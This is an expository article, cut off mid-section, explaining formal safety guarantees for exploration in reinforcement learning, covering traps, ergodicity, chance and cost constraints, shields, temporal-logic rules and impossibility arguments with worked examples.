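# Provable safety guarantees for exploration in reinforcement learning

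## What does it mean to guarantee that a learning agent explores safely?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and observing the results. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. To find out which actions lead to high rewards, it has to try some whose effects it does not yet know. Researchers call this exploration. A bad action in a video game only loses a few points, but one in a power plant or on a road can cause permanent damage. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial without causing serious damage. Much of the research on it looks for methods with a proof that damage will not happen, or will happen only with a small probability that the user sets beforehand.

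### A helicopter that learns to fly

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start with the example of a person learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. The novice repeatedly spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, then puts it down, staying low enough to land safely if the power is cut. Moldovan and Abbeel wanted learning algorithms to explore as cautiously, and found that most ignored safety.

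The helicopter's state at any moment consists of its position, speed and tilt, and whether it is intact. The agent chooses an action, such as a rotor setting. The helicopter then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, such as a point for every second of steady hovering. A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, possibly at random. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and not on earlier history, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Most of the theorems in this field are about MDPs.

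The agent usually aims to maximise the expected value of the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Moldovan and Abbeel interpret discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ at each step that someone ends the experiment and recalls the helicopter.

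A policy can maximise return and still be dangerous. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1 per cent of trips on average. The quiet route takes 20 steps and carries no risk. The crowded route has the higher expected return per trip, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred trips and will almost surely be destroyed eventually. On these numbers, if the designers discount from one trip to the next by a factor below about 0.92, the crowded route is the optimal policy, so a perfectly informed agent would take it.

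The helicopter's agent is far from perfectly informed, so it has to explore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal given current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. One common method, epsilon-greedy, occasionally takes a random action. Another, R-max, treats every unfamiliar action as though it earned the highest possible reward, so flying upside down a metre above the ground is attractive to an R-max agent that has never done it.

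Learning often proceeds in episodes. The agent acts for a number of steps, then a reset returns it to a starting state for the next episode. Regret is the reward that the agent loses while learning, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\pi_n$ is the policy used in episode $n$, the cumulative regret over $N$ episodes is $\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n)\right)$. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, with $\pi^*$ as the best policy that also respects the safety limit.

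### Traps, resets and ergodicity

Regret is a sensible measure if each mistake does little harm and the agent can go on to do better. But some mistakes lead to a trap, which is a state or set of states from which the agent can no longer achieve good long-run results. The wrecked helicopter is an obvious example.

Other traps are not apparent when the agent enters them. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) simulated a simplified gas turbine with two quantities, the fuel $f$ and a "humming" $h$ in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine if it grows too strong. At each step the agent raises, holds or cuts the fuel by 0.05. The new humming is the larger of $2fh$ and $f/5$, so it grows at every step while $f$ is above 0.5. A reward below −1 counts as damage.

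Suppose the agent starts from zero and raises the fuel at every step. The reward keeps rising, reaching 2.86 at $f = 0.85$ and 3.14 at $f = 0.90$. The agent can still avoid damage if it starts cutting fuel at 0.85, but not if it waits until 0.90. Even if it then cuts fuel at every step, the humming rises from 1.8 to 3.0, 4.8, 7.2 and 10.1, and the reward falls to about −2 on the fourth cut. Hans and colleagues call a state like this supercritical, meaning that no policy starting there can guarantee that the agent avoids damage.

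Resets let an agent learn from entering a state it could not otherwise leave. They are easy in a simulator, but resetting a real helicopter after a crash means replacing it. A theorem's assumptions about resets therefore matter, and they vary a good deal. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, let a trial begin in any state but do not allow it to be stopped midway, so an agent cannot avoid a collision by halting the experiment just before impact. Wendl and colleagues point to one earlier method that relied on a manual reset at every time step, and to another that needed an emergency stop able to freeze time in any state.

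Many theorems about efficient exploration assume that the environment has no traps. In this literature, an environment is ergodic if, for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$, there is a policy that takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$ with probability 1, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors present this as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in practical problems; most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. The efficiency results don't hold without ergodicity. In their simulation of a rover on Martian terrain, the standard exploration method soon got the rover stuck in a crater.

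Some papers use "ergodic" in a stricter sense. *Ergodic* in the sense above is close to what *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) defines as a *communicating* MDP, one in which some policy makes any given state accessible from any other. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reserves "ergodic" for MDPs in which every fixed, non-random policy keeps the agent circulating through all the states. A helicopter that a mechanic repairs after each crash would be ergodic in the weaker sense, since no crash is final, but not in the stricter sense, because under the policy of never taking off it never visits the air. The weaker usage dates back at least to *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002), which asked only that some policy visit every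 state infinitely often. The weaker sense applies from here on.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

Researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s. In 2008, Hans and colleagues, several of them at Siemens, objected that existing methods either assumed the agent already knew how the system behaved or tolerated undesirable states while it learned. Neither was acceptable for an agent about to take control of a production turbine. The group presented "safe exploration" as a problem of its own, though their solution relied on simulation and did not include a theorem of the modern kind.

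*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during deployment doesn't guarantee safety during learning, since an agent may fly perfectly once trained but crash many times in training. According to Yang and colleagues, safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, as well as the final one.

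The need for a safety guarantee depends on where the agent trains. If engineers have an accurate simulator, they can train the agent there, where crashes do no harm, and install only the finished policy. But Yang and colleagues observe that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots or road traffic. An agent trained in simulation that keeps learning in the real world will still meet situations that the simulator got wrong.

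Safety throughout learning is the harder requirement, mainly because even the first policies must be safe, and they are based on the least data. The agent can't simply collect more data, because it may do so only in places it already has reason to think are safe, and it must infer from that data what other places are like. García and Fernández point out that an agent with no outside knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. The agent also can't make up for early safety failures with later successes, as it can with reward. Wendl and colleagues treat this as the central problem, since an agent may perform below its best while it learns but must stay within the safety limit in every episode.

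In 2016, Amodei and colleagues brought safe exploration into AI safety as one of a handful of practical research problems, and judged it arguably the most studied of them. They noted that engineers could often rely on hard-coded protection, such as a routine that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works as long as the designers can list everything that might go wrong. They probably can't do that for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, so Amodei and colleagues concluded that a more principled approach was needed. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge, and report both high-probability safety guarantees throughout learning and trials on robot hardware.

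### The parts of a guarantee

Understanding any theorem in this field requires identifying the property it guarantees, the period over which the property holds, the probability that it holds, and the assumptions behind the guarantee.

A theorem that Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) prove in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* has all four in plain view. Their example is a rover on Mars, which moves over a finite map of locations. Each location $s$ has a safety value $g(s)$ that the rover does not know in advance and can only measure with some noise. The engineers choose a threshold $h$ and a small number $\delta$. Under four numbered assumptions, a rover that follows the algorithm has

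$$g(s_t) \geq h \ \text{ for all } t \geq 0, \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

The property is that the rover's location meets the threshold, though researchers have proposed several competing definitions of "safe". The period is every step from the first onward, without end, so it includes all of the learning. The probability that the property holds at every one of these steps is at least $1-\delta$. The chance that the safety claim does not hold is therefore at most $\delta$, which is called the failure probability.

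The guarantee rests on four assumptions. First, the measurement noise must average out to zero, with large errors about as rare as under a bell curve. Second, the rover must start in a set of locations already known to be safe. Without such a set, safe exploration is "hopeless", according to *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), which presents a forerunner of this algorithm. Third, the safety value must not change too steeply from place to place. For a known constant $L$, two locations a distance $d$ apart may differ in safety by at most $Ld$ (a condition called Lipschitz continuity). The fourth assumption concerns a weighting function inside the algorithm, which the designers can choose so that the assumption holds.

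The theorem also assumes that the map is finite and that the rover knows beforehand exactly where each action will take it, so it doesn't cover a rover whose wheels slip unpredictably in sand. These two conditions are easy to miss because they are in the problem description, not among the numbered assumptions.

The algorithm uses its noisy measurements to compute an interval of plausible safety values for each location. Murali, Deka and Baumann first show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these intervals contain the true values at all times. If they do, and $L$ is large enough, every location the algorithm admits is safe, because it admits a new location only when the lower end of the interval at an already certified location, minus $L$ times the distance between the two, is at least $h$. So $\delta$ accounts for misleading noise, but not for the chance that the engineers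 chose $L$ too small and the terrain has a cliff steeper than they allowed for. In that case the theorem does not apply, and the true chance of an accident could be anything. In tests on artificial grids and on real Martian terrain data, Murali and colleagues recorded no violations.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, their review of the field, that any safety guarantee can derive only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. It can be proved that no guarantee is possible without assumptions.

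The probability in a safety guarantee has to be read together with the period it covers. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the main safety theorem holds with probability at least $1-T\delta$ over $T$ rounds of learning. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a thousand rounds, this lower bound is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To keep the total failure probability at 5 per cent over the same number of rounds, a user has to set $\delta$ to 0.00005. The $\delta$ in the rover theorem doesn't need this adjustment because it already covers the whole run.

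Even the meaning of $\delta$ varies between papers. Moldovan and Abbeel use it for the probability that things go well, so $\delta = 0.98$ is cautious in their paper but would be reckless in the rover theorem.

The safety property needs the same scrutiny. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm satisfies its safety constraint in every episode. Although this sounds much like the rover theorem, the constraint limits only expected total cost, with later costs discounted, so it can allow a single bad accident if the expected cost stays low. The proof also assumes more than the rover theorem does, because the agent must start with a complete safe policy, cautious and perhaps mediocre, that it can fall back on.

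### Two senses of "proof"

The results so far are theorems about learning algorithms. Researchers prove, usually by hand, that an algorithm behaves safely in every environment that meets certain assumptions. The agent does not know which of those environments it is in and finds out by collecting data.

"Proof" can also mean that a computer program establishes that a statement is true of an engineer's model of the system, either by checking a formal proof line by line or by calculating everything the modelled system could do. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys methods that apply such calculations to single actions. Before the agent acts, a program computes a set containing every state the action could lead to, deliberately overestimating the set's size. It allows the action only if all of those states are safe and each leaves at least one further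 action that would pass the same test. The program will sometimes reject a harmless action, but it never allows one that is unsafe in the model. If the system starts in a state where some action passes, it can stay safe to the end of the episode. The agent can use almost any learning algorithm, because the proof does not depend on how it learns.

A guarantee of this second kind has the same four parts, but it need not allow any probability of failure, which is why Krasowski and colleagues call such guarantees "hard". It depends almost entirely on the model, which has to include every behaviour of the real system that matters for safety. For the helicopter, the model would need bounds on wind gusts and motor lag, fixed before the first flight. Krasowski and colleagues write that the approach is not applicable where no such model exists.

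## What do researchers mean by "safe"?

Krasowski and colleagues sort the research into three levels, of which hard guarantees are the strictest. Probabilistic guarantees only keep the chance of an unsafe event below some bound. Soft constraints make safety part of what the agent optimises, so it can still try anything while it learns. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) illustrates the levels with a vehicle that must reach a goal while an obstacle crosses its path. With a soft constraint, the vehicle slightly collides with the obstacle. With a probabilistic guarantee, it stays clear within the bounds of a confidence interval. With a hard guarantee, it slows down to let the obstacle pass in front and reaches the goal later.

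These levels are only a rough guide. Two papers at the same level may use definitions that disagree about which policies are safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that "different safe-RL papers solve different problems". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common formulas for a safety constraint and shows how they are related.

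### Limits on unsafe states

Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, such as those in which the helicopter hits the ground, and let $T$ be the number of steps in a run. The strictest definition is that the agent is never in an unsafe state:

$$s_t \notin U \ \text{ for every } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

Some authors require this of every outcome their model allows, and others require it with probability 1. Either requirement may be impossible to meet. If the designers model wind gusts with a bell curve, gusts have no maximum strength, so there is always some chance of one that no policy can withstand. Krasowski notes that only probabilistic guarantees are possible when disturbances are unbounded in this way.

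A weaker definition limits the probability of any violation over the whole run to a number $p$:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_t \in U \text{ for at least one } t \leq T\right) \leq p.$$

Control engineers call this a joint chance constraint. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) adopts it because keeping every possible run safe is too ambitious, while a limit on average cost can be too lax for uses like driving, where one collision is unacceptable.

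Other authors limit the probability separately at each step:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_t \in U\right) \leq q \ \text{ for every } t \leq T.$$

Brunke and colleagues use a bound of this form for the middle of their three safety levels. The bound looks similar to the whole-run limit but can be much weaker.

### Small risks over many steps

A whole-run limit implies a per-step limit of the same size, because an agent that is unsafe at step 40 has been unsafe at least once. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision at each step and works for 100,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one collision is

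$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

The chance of finishing without a collision is about 1 in 22,000.

If the steps are not independent, the same per-step risk can mean very different whole-run risks. Suppose one robot in 10,000 leaves the factory with a broken sensor and scrapes along walls at every step, while the others never touch anything. The per-step risk and the whole-run risk are then both 1 in 10,000. If instead every robot has a fault that causes a collision exactly once every 10,000 steps, starting at a random point, the per-step risk is the same, but a collision within 10,000 steps is certain.

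Designers who know only the per-step risk can use Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Limiting the risk at each step to $q = p/T$ therefore limits the risk over a run of $T$ steps to $p$, however the steps depend on one another. Keeping the whole-run risk to 5 per cent over 100,000 steps this way requires a $q$ of 1 in 2 million. The per-step and whole-run limits are the same only when they are zero, because zero risk at every step adds up to zero risk over the run.

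The meaning of a limit on $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in U)$ also depends on what counts as "unsafe at step $t$". If a collision destroys the robot and the wreck counts as unsafe from then on, $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in U)$ is the chance that the robot has crashed by step $t$. A limit on that chance at the last step is therefore a limit on the risk of a crash over the whole run. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to simplify its calculations. By contrast, the robot with a 99.995 per cent chance of collision has a limit only on the risk of a new accident at each step.

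Limits on single actions have the same weakness. A shield is a component that checks each proposed action against a model and replaces any that fail the check. One practical type blocks an action only if it raises the probability of eventually reaching a bad state by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the limit for the whole run is 10 per cent, and such a shield allows two successive actions that together exceed it. The second action is acceptable only if the agent did not take the risky option first, so the shield would need a record of the agent's earlier actions.

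### Limits on total cost

A set of unsafe states treats a scratched panel and a destroyed aircraft alike. Many papers replace it with a cost function $c(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each state and action, and limit the expected total. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP. The agent's task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq d,$$

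where $d$ is the cost limit. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this definition to its mathematical convenience: expected cost has the same form as expected return, so the two are easy to combine.

The limit applies to an average, and very different policies can have the same average. If the limit is 1 per episode, without discounting, a policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other is acceptable, because its expected cost is exactly 1. So is a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to the first kind of result, in which many safe runs offset a rare catastrophe. Chen and colleagues object to the second, in which every run contains a violation.

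An expected-cost limit restricts large costs to some extent. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives $\mathbb{P}(\text{total cost} \geq a) \leq d/a$. With $d = 1$, the total cost can reach 100 or more in at most 1 per cent of episodes, which is exactly how often it does in the example.

Discounting weakens the limit further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds about 0.66 to the total. A policy that is certain to cause this damage but no other still meets a limit of 1.

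One remedy is to limit the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) defines each constraint by a cost function, a budget and an allowed probability of violation. Another remedy is to set $d$ to zero, so that a policy complies only if it incurs zero cost with probability 1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that this is the real aim in many applications and that a positive limit misrepresents it. But with such a strict aim, existing methods tend to reduce cost and neglect the task.

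Krasowski et al. and Brunke et al. both place limits on expected cost in the lowest of their safety levels. Such limits can mislead readers, because a rigorous theorem may guarantee a weak property. For example, Vignola et al. prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy their agent uses while learning respects the expected-cost limit. The failure probability $2\delta$ covers only unlucky data and sampling during learning. Even when every policy respects the limit, an individual run can exceed it, because the limit applies only to the expected cost.

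In practice, though, methods that use weaker definitions of safety have tended to have weaker guarantees. Wachi and colleagues tabulated representative methods and marked which guarantee safety during training and which do so only after learning has converged. Among methods that learn by interacting with the environment under an expected-cost limit, they credited only one with a guarantee during training. Among methods that limit the cost at every step with probability 1, they credited nine out of ten.

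### Converting one definition into another

An expected-cost limit can enforce a whole-run limit. Suppose each step in $U$ has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and costs are not discounted. The expected total cost is then the expected number of unsafe steps. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed this number, so a cost limit of $d = p$ keeps the whole-run risk at or below $p$.

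A policy can meet a limit on whole-run risk without meeting the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Suppose a robot stays out of $U$ in 99 per cent of its episodes but spends all 100 steps there in the other 1 per cent. Its whole-run risk is 1 per cent, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, a hundred times the limit of 0.01 that the conversion would set. Designers who use the conversion therefore rule out some policies that meet their actual requirement. Chen and colleagues bound the resulting loss of return at roughly $\lambda p$, where $\lambda$ is the return the agent would gain per unit increase in the limit.

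The conversion becomes exact if only the first violation in a run has a cost. If that cost is 1, the expected cost of a run is the probability that it contains a violation. The agent's state needs one extra bit to record whether a violation has already happened. A whole-run limit is therefore a limit on expected cost in a slightly larger MDP. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress that the usual cumulative-cost limit is not equivalent to a whole-run limit, and present a method that can handle both. They used it to train control policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, though some of their theorems' assumptions did not hold in these experiments.

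Wachi and colleagues use a similar technique for a limit on total cost that must hold with probability 1. If the budget is 5 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 3, the next step may add at most 2 (ignoring discounting). The limit on the total thus becomes a limit at every step, provided that the agent tracks the remaining budget.

### Rules about the order of events

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the helicopter must not take off until a mechanic has inspected it. Being in the air is then safe only if the inspection came first, so no set of positions and speeds can express the rule.

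Researchers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language originally developed for checking the behaviour of computer systems. Its operators include G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where the rule "G up" requires the pole always to stay upright. The helicopter's rule is

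$$(\neg\,\text{airborne} \ \mathrm{U} \ \text{inspected}) \ \lor \ \mathrm{G}\,\neg\,\text{airborne},$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". The second part covers the case in which the mechanic never comes and the helicopter never flies. For a rule $\varphi$, the safety requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(\text{the run satisfies } \varphi\right) \geq 1 - p.$$

"Never enter $U$" is a rule of this kind, so over an unlimited run the whole-run definition is a special case. Conversely, some of these rules can be converted to the whole-run definition. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) do this for *safety formulas*, which are rules whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be undone later. They attach to the MDP a small automaton that tracks the relevant history, which for the helicopter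 is only whether the inspection has taken place. "Airborne and not inspected" is then an ordinary unsafe state of the enlarged MDP, and the task is again to keep the probability of reaching it below $p$.

"Eventually return to base" is not a safety formula, because the helicopter might still come back however long it has been away. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee to learn a near-optimal policy from a finite amount of data when no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the rule has been kept. This applies to "eventually" rules and to "never" rules with no time limit. An action may have a tiny, unknown chance of leading to the forbidden state, and the agent may not see this happen in any given number of trials.

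### Never much worse than a baseline

Many systems already have a controller that works tolerably well. Their operators may be willing to let a learning agent take over only if it does not perform much worse in the meantime. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call this conservative exploration. If $\pi_b$ is the existing baseline policy, $\pi_j$ the policy in episode $j$ and $J$ the expected return, they require

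$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} J(\pi_j) \geq (1-\alpha)\, k\, J(\pi_b) \ \text{ for every } k,$$

with high probability. The number $\alpha$ is the share of the baseline's return that the operators are prepared to lose.

Garcelon and colleagues compare the agent's expected return with the baseline's. They first considered comparing the rewards that each actually receives, but no algorithm could guarantee that the agent would keep up, because even the optimal policy sometimes has an unlucky run and falls behind. Because the guarantee concerns expected returns, it does not cover the outcome of any particular episode.

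The sum allows an agent to offset a bad episode with good performance in earlier ones. Suppose the baseline has an expected return of 100 per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.1. After nine episodes with the baseline policy, the agent has a total of 900, exactly the amount required after ten. It may therefore use a policy with an expected return of zero in the tenth. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by requiring $J(\pi_k) \geq J(\pi_b) - \kappa$ in every episode $k$, where $\kappa$ is the loss the operators will tolerate. The paper's example is a robot that must not suffer damage in any episode while it learns to walk. This version is a special case of a constrained MDP in which the cost is lost reward.

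However, *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that a baseline requirement restricts the learning algorithm, whereas a constrained MDP restricts the policy the agent is trying to find. The policy with the highest return always satisfies the baseline requirement, but it may violate a constrained MDP's cost limit.

Performing as well as a baseline doesn't imply avoiding $U$, since the baseline itself may crash occasionally and still earn a good return. Avoiding $U$ doesn't guarantee good performance either, since a helicopter that never leaves its hangar meets the strictest definition of safety but performs much worse than almost any baseline.

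### What people must supply, and what remains uncovered

Someone must fill in the details of these definitions before an agent can apply them. The table lists the details each definition requires, with an example of what a fully compliant agent may still do.

| Definition | People must supply | A compliant agent may still |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe state at any step | Unsafe set | End the run in a state where a crash is unavoidable |
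| Whole-run risk at most $p$ | Unsafe set, $p$ | Fail on purpose in some runs |
| Per-step risk at most $q$ | Unsafe set, $q$ | Be almost certain to fail in a long run |
| Expected total cost at most $d$ | Cost function, discount factor, $d$ | Cause a rare disaster |
| Return close to a baseline's | Baseline policy, reward function, tolerated loss | Do any damage that hardly lowers expected reward |
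| Temporal-logic rule with probability $1-p$ | Rule, labels for states, $p$ | Do anything the rule does not mention |

Defining an unsafe set is hard. Krasowski writes that people understand "never collide" intuitively, but that turning it into a precise specification is often tedious. A specification that is too cautious may permit only standing still at a junction, while one that covers only collisions omits the traffic rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says the main downside of its method is that someone must provide an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and when. Cost functions also need tuning, which Chen and colleagues describe as time-consuming and different for every problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) has the agent infer both the cost function and the limit from human preferences. A guarantee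 about inferred costs can protect people only to the extent that the inference is correct.

Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers often settle for a narrower definition, called "legal" or "passive" safety, in which an unavoidable accident caused by someone else does not count as a violation. A self-driving car may therefore meet its specification even when another driver causes an unavoidable crash that injures the car's passengers.

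Every definition based on an unsafe set leaves out the severity of harm. A cost function can include it, but only if someone decides how many scratched panels are as bad as one injured person. Adding up costs also assumes that enough minor harms are as bad as a major one.

The definitions also fail to separate violations that can be reversed from those that cannot. Schmid and colleagues contrast an office that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C, which the heating and cooling system can correct, with an aircraft crash, which is irreversible. A whole-run limit treats both as violations and lets the agent fail as often as the limit allows. In their simplest example, one action has no cost but always ends in an unsafe state, while another has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. If the agent must be safe with a probability of at least 25 per cent, the policy with the lowest expected cost chooses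 each action half the time. It therefore takes the action that is certain to fail in half of all runs, although always taking the other would double its probability of being safe to 50 per cent. This trade-off may be sensible for an office, but for an aircraft it would mean accepting avoidable crashes to save fuel. Schmid and colleagues therefore propose counting the costs of safe runs only.

A fixed time horizon can also let a definition of safety miss unavoidable failures. Under the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, the last state of an episode must be safe but need not leave the agent a further safe action. A falling helicopter therefore meets the requirement if the episode ends just before impact, as does the gas turbine that could no longer be saved, if the episode ends early enough. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining safety as the ability to return to a known state. Baseline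 guarantees can rest on the assumption that no mistake is permanent. Garcelon and colleagues, for example, prove their main result for environments that are ergodic in the stricter sense, where the agent can recover from any mistake.

Each definition covers only the harms that someone has included in the unsafe set, the costs, the reward or the rule. If a delivery robot's unsafe set contains only collisions, the robot can block a fire exit and still satisfy the strictest definition in the table.

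## Why is no guarantee possible without assumptions about the environment?

Even if the designers have listed every harm correctly, so that the robot's unsafe set includes blocked fire exits as well as collisions, the robot still has to know which of its actions lead to those harms. If it starts with no information about its environment, it can find out only by acting, and no algorithm can then guarantee either safety or good performance.

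### Two environments that look the same

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the argument with two actions, $a$ and $b$. In environment A, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which it takes $a$. If it ever takes $b$, it enters a trap and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. Environment B is the same, but with $a$ and $b$ swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

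Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes A from B, so it must choose the same way in both. Let $p$ be the probability that it takes $b$ first, and let the run last $T$ steps. The best policy earns $T$ in either environment. In A, the agent loses all of this with probability $p$, so its expected regret is at least $pT$. In B, its expected regret is at least $(1-p)T$. The two bounds sum to $T$, so the agent's expected regret is at least $T/2$ in at least one environment.

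Researchers usually want sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Here the average loss stays at half the attainable reward or more in at least one of the environments, however long the run. By the same calculation, the agent has at least a 50 per cent chance of entering the trap in at least one of A and B, so no theorem that covers both can guarantee a lower failure probability. Faster computers or a better learning rule would not help, because the agent gets the only informative observation after it has made the irreversible choice.

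*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) had already used almost the same example, with the same two names, to show that no single system can do well in every environment.

Suppose the agent has a third action, $c$, which it knows to be harmless and worth 0.5 per step. It can be sure of avoiding the trap only by always taking $c$, which gives up half the attainable reward. Plaut and colleagues describe the general dilemma: the agent cannot neglect an untried action because it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk it because it might lead to disaster.

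The argument also works without traps. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) is about bandits, problems where an action earns a reward but does not affect the agent's later situation. If rewards are bounded, one mistake loses a limited amount of reward, so trying every action is an acceptable risk. The paper removes the lower bound on rewards, so a single action can do irreparable harm, and proves two impossibility results about how much caution an agent needs and how much caution can achieve.

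### Three ways around the argument

Most theorems about efficient learning avoid the problem by assuming resets or ergodicity. If A and B both reset every 100 steps, an agent that takes the wrong action at the start loses at most 100 in reward, learns which environment it is in, and acts correctly in every later episode, so its regret never exceeds 100. In an ergodic environment, the agent can recover from a mistake and loses only the rewards it misses before it does.

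Another option is to leave the trap in place and redefine regret, comparing the agent with the best policy available from its present position rather than with a policy that was right from the start. Hutter noted in 2000 that the fatal choice then counts as one wrong decision instead of a loss of $T$ rewards. He thought this fairer, because a single decision made with too little information deserves little blame. This may be a reasonable way to judge an agent, but it does not prevent a fatal choice, such as one that crashes a helicopter.

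Kosoy found the same measure in some work on episodic learning. These papers don't require the environment to reset between episodes, but they calculate each episode's regret taking the results of earlier episodes as given, so an agent stuck in a trap can still have sublinear regret. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear regret in this sense for sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

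### Asymptotic optimality

The best-known guarantee of this kind is asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter defined it in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) for agents that know almost nothing about their environment. The next observation and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the environment never resets. The environment need only be computable, meaning that a program could calculate its behaviour (or its probabilities, in later work that allows for chance).

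Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$ and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that the agent gives to step $k$, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right], \quad \text{where } \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k.$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value on a scale from 0 to 1 at every step. Let $V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy can achieve from the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

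$$V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \ \text{ with probability 1.}$$

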